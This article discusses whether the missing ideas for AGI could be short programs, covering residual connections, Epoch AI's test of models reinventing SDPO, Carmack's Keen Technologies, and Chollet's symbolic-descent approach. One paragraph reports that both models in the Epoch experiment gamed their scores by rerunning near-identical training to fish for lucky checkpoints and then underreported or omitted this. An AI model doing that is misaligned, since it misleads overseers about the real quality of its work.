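A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, whereas in the older design the output replaced the input. Deeper networks should have been at least as good as shallow ones even in the older design, since the extra layers could pass their input along unchanged, but training had trouble finding weights that did this. With a residual connection, a layer only has to output zeros to leave its input unchanged.

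He and his colleagues trained networks to sort photographs into a thousand categories and measured how often the first guess was wrong.

| Layers | Error without residual connections | Error with them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |

Anyone who had tried the idea only in an 18-layer network would have seen no gain in accuracy. It improved accuracy in deeper networks, which required fast GPUs and more than a million labeled photographs.

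Researchers had been training networks by backpropagation since the 1980s, so the extra four characters took about thirty years to add. Part of the idea was already in print. LSTM, which Schmidhuber helped to publish in 1997, carries its memory forward by addition, and in May 2015 he and two colleagues described very deep networks that used a more complicated version of the same trick. This history supports Carmack's suspicion that early versions of the missing ideas already exist. It also shows that a short idea can be in print for years before somebody uses it in the right setting.

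People still find such ideas in code that many others have studied. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, a new optimizer called Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Muon's central calculation takes fewer than a dozen lines. Adam, the optimizer it partly replaced, had been the usual choice for most of a decade.

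### Seven lines and 3,000 GPU-hours

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI systems can make a discovery of this kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen.

The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It improves on a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a language model answers the same question several times and each answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares that reward with the average, $\bar r$, and adjusts every token in the answer by the same amount. SDPO also uses written feedback $f$, such as an error message. The model rereads its answer with the feedback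 in view and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token $y_t$:

$$A^{\text{GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r, \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. A positive $A$ makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

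In one example, a model had to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." GRPO would treat every token of a failed answer as equally bad. Under SDPO, if the probability of the plus sign fell from 0.9 to 0.1 once the model saw the feedback, that token would get $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, while harmless tokens would get values close to zero. On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8 percent accuracy, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO.

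Hübotter and colleagues give the core of the method in 16 lines of pseudocode, or seven without comments and blank lines. Those lines rely on functions in an existing training program, and the full version needs more code to save memory and keep training stable. Even so, most of what is new would fit on the back of an envelope, the measure Carmack used.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method without internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars. Hübotter and colleagues used about 24 GPU-hours for a typical run on science questions, so each model had enough for roughly 125 runs of that size.

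Sol's method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain when the two were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous assessment gives 35 percent, but it doesn't adjust for how much Sol's method slowed training. The improvement seems to have come from techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance differences between them. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved copies of the weights). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out.

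Knowing about SDPO helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did not match its results. Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short. Turning an idea into a working program evidently requires getting details right that seven lines of pseudocode don't capture.

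The experiment covered only one method and had no human comparison group. Most human researchers, given the same budget and told to invent something as good as SDPO, would probably fail too. Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked, and nobody counts the teams whose ideas failed. The SDPO paper has eleven authors, which may suggest that the method would be hard to find alone, but doesn't prove that one person couldn't have found it.

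AI systems do much better when the goal is a number they can check. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a speed record for training a small image-recognition network to 94 percent accuracy on a single GPU. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites an AI system that made a calculation used in AlphaFold run more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who set that task said the system's strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better".

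Open-ended questions are harder for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents were given the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Finding AGI's missing ideas looks more like this kind of research than like setting a speed record, because nobody has a score that reliably rises as a system gets closer to general intelligence.

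### Keen Technologies' robot

Carmack has been looking for the missing ideas since before he founded Keen Technologies. In the 2021 interview with Kushner, he said he wanted a "clever hack" that might achieve artificial general intelligence with 1 percent of the resources of the mainstream approach. He had found such shortcuts before, when he made game scenery scroll smoothly on home computers that seemed too slow for it.

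In September 2023 Carmack brought in Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) gives their goal as a genuine AI prototype by 2030, including "signs of life". So Carmack was no longer relying on one person to make the discoveries, even before the partnership produced anything. By May 2025 he had a team of six, according to Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*.

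That month Carmack presented the team's Atari-playing robot. DeepMind's software had long since outscored people at Atari games in simulation, but the physical version had problems that don't appear in simulation. The robot learned reasonably well with the camera fixed in place, but what it learned did not transfer to a different setup, whereas a person can move to another chair and keep playing. The three motors that moved the joystick added a delay, and they sometimes triggered actions the program had not chosen, such as firing the side guns in the game *Atlantis*.

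Some of these difficulties are ordinary engineering problems. The failure to transfer is more serious, because a general learner should cope with a new camera angle. If the learning algorithm is at fault, coding it more carefully won't fix the problem.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) turned the work into a platform that other laboratories can build. The platform consists of the joystick robot, an ordinary camera, a desktop computer and a device called the Atari Devbox, which puts both the game and the reward signal on the screen. The robot therefore still gets a ready-made score, whereas Carmack's goal in 2022 was a system that could learn an unfamiliar task without one. This equipment may help somebody search for the missing ideas, but it doesn't supply them.

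In July 2026, a month before the conference presentation, Sutton and Khurram Javed, the paper's first author, left Keen to start a company called Oak Lab. Sutton considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab hopes eventually to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

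Sutton praised Carmack and described the new path as only "slightly different", but the difference over tools looks large. Carmack thought in 2023 that existing deep-learning tools would almost certainly be enough for AGI. If the methods need a thorough reworking, some of the code he left out of his estimate because it already existed may have to be rewritten, though the core could still be short.

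Keen's own schedule runs to 2030, so it is not late. But four years after its first funding round, it has not announced a general learner, and two of the people best placed to find one now work elsewhere.

### Symbolic descent and AlexNot

Chollet's company, Ndea, plans instead to automate discovery. He calls its search for short programs symbolic descent, by analogy with gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights.

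The main difficulty with symbolic descent is that code can't be adjusted gradually, as a network's weights can. Changing a weight from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the network's output slightly, so the training program can calculate which direction is better. But there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a minus sign. Changing one character can fix a program or wreck it, and a program one character away from perfect may score no better than nonsense. The search therefore needs another guide, and Chollet proposes a neural network that suggests which pieces of code to try. So far he has described symbolic descent as a plan and given no test scores for it.

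*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a small independent project that uses a similar approach to solve Chollet's ARC puzzles without a neural network. Each puzzle has two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot keeps a population of short candidate programs, varies them, and favors those that are simple and reproduce the examples with few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as counting and movement, guide what it tries first.

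AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public test puzzles (13.33 percent) in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. In 2025, the language model GPT-4.5 scored zero on ARC-AGI-2 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 1 to 2 percent, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

Much larger systems have since scored far higher. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent by February 2026, though on a different set of puzzles from the same benchmark. AlexNot's result shows that short programs and a well-guided search can solve some of the puzzles with very few resources, but not that they are enough on their own. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. When they combined AlexNot with the winning neural system from the 2025 contest, the pair scored 31.53 percent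 on the contest's leaderboard. The combination did better than either part alone, which is encouraging for Chollet's mixed design.

AlexNot also depends on its authors' discoveries, since they decided that counting and movement mattered and wrote detectors for them. Ndea hopes its system will find such abstractions itself, which is harder than using them.

A very small change greatly improved a very large model's score on the newer ARC-AGI-3, the set of small video games without instructions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official test program, and 38.3 percent when OpenAI turned on two settings. One setting lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condenses a long history so that the model can continue. The settings take almost no code, and OpenAI did not have to discover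 them for the benchmark because it already used both in its products.

### Long programs by one person

Case and Danger built AlexNot as a pair, with help on the code and research from Anthropic's Claude models. Such help also weakens Carmack's argument, because it lets one person produce long programs much faster. He contrasted AGI with programs like Chrome and Twitter, whose 20 million or more lines would take one person over twenty years to type. A model that produces 100 tokens a second, at ten tokens a line, would write 20 million lines in 23 days. At $10 per million tokens, this would cost $2,000.

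Getting that much code to work is much harder, but some people are now doing it for programs that used to take whole teams to write. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished products, a job that had taken groups of volunteers years. That month decomp.dev, a site for such projects, announced that it would close and blamed AI for breaking the community side of the hobby. Other people used AI to clone Adobe and Microsoft Office products, and most of the clones worked.

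Carmack welcomes the change. Willison quotes Carmack's 2025 prediction that AI tools would help the best programmers do even more while "enabling smaller teams to accomplish more". But a program that one person could write is no longer necessarily short. If AGI needed ten million lines of well-understood code, a small company might still be able to produce them, so an individual's chances of writing it depend less on Carmack's line count than they did in 2022.

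The rebuilt games were easier to check than AGI would be. A hobbyist can compile the reconstructed code and compare the result with the original game, and a computer can repeat that check thousands of times unattended. Carmack described the same difference to Kushner. When he wrote his early games, he could look at arcade machines and expensive graphics computers that already did what he wanted. For AI there was only the brain, which proves that intelligence is possible but can't be used to check a program line by line.

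AI systems have started to take over more of the work between major insights. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports that Anthropic said Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Carmack's missing insights would presumably be paradigm shifts, which Anthropic's statement leaves to people. If AI systems learn to find those too, one person could direct the whole project, whether the program had ten thousand lines or ten million.
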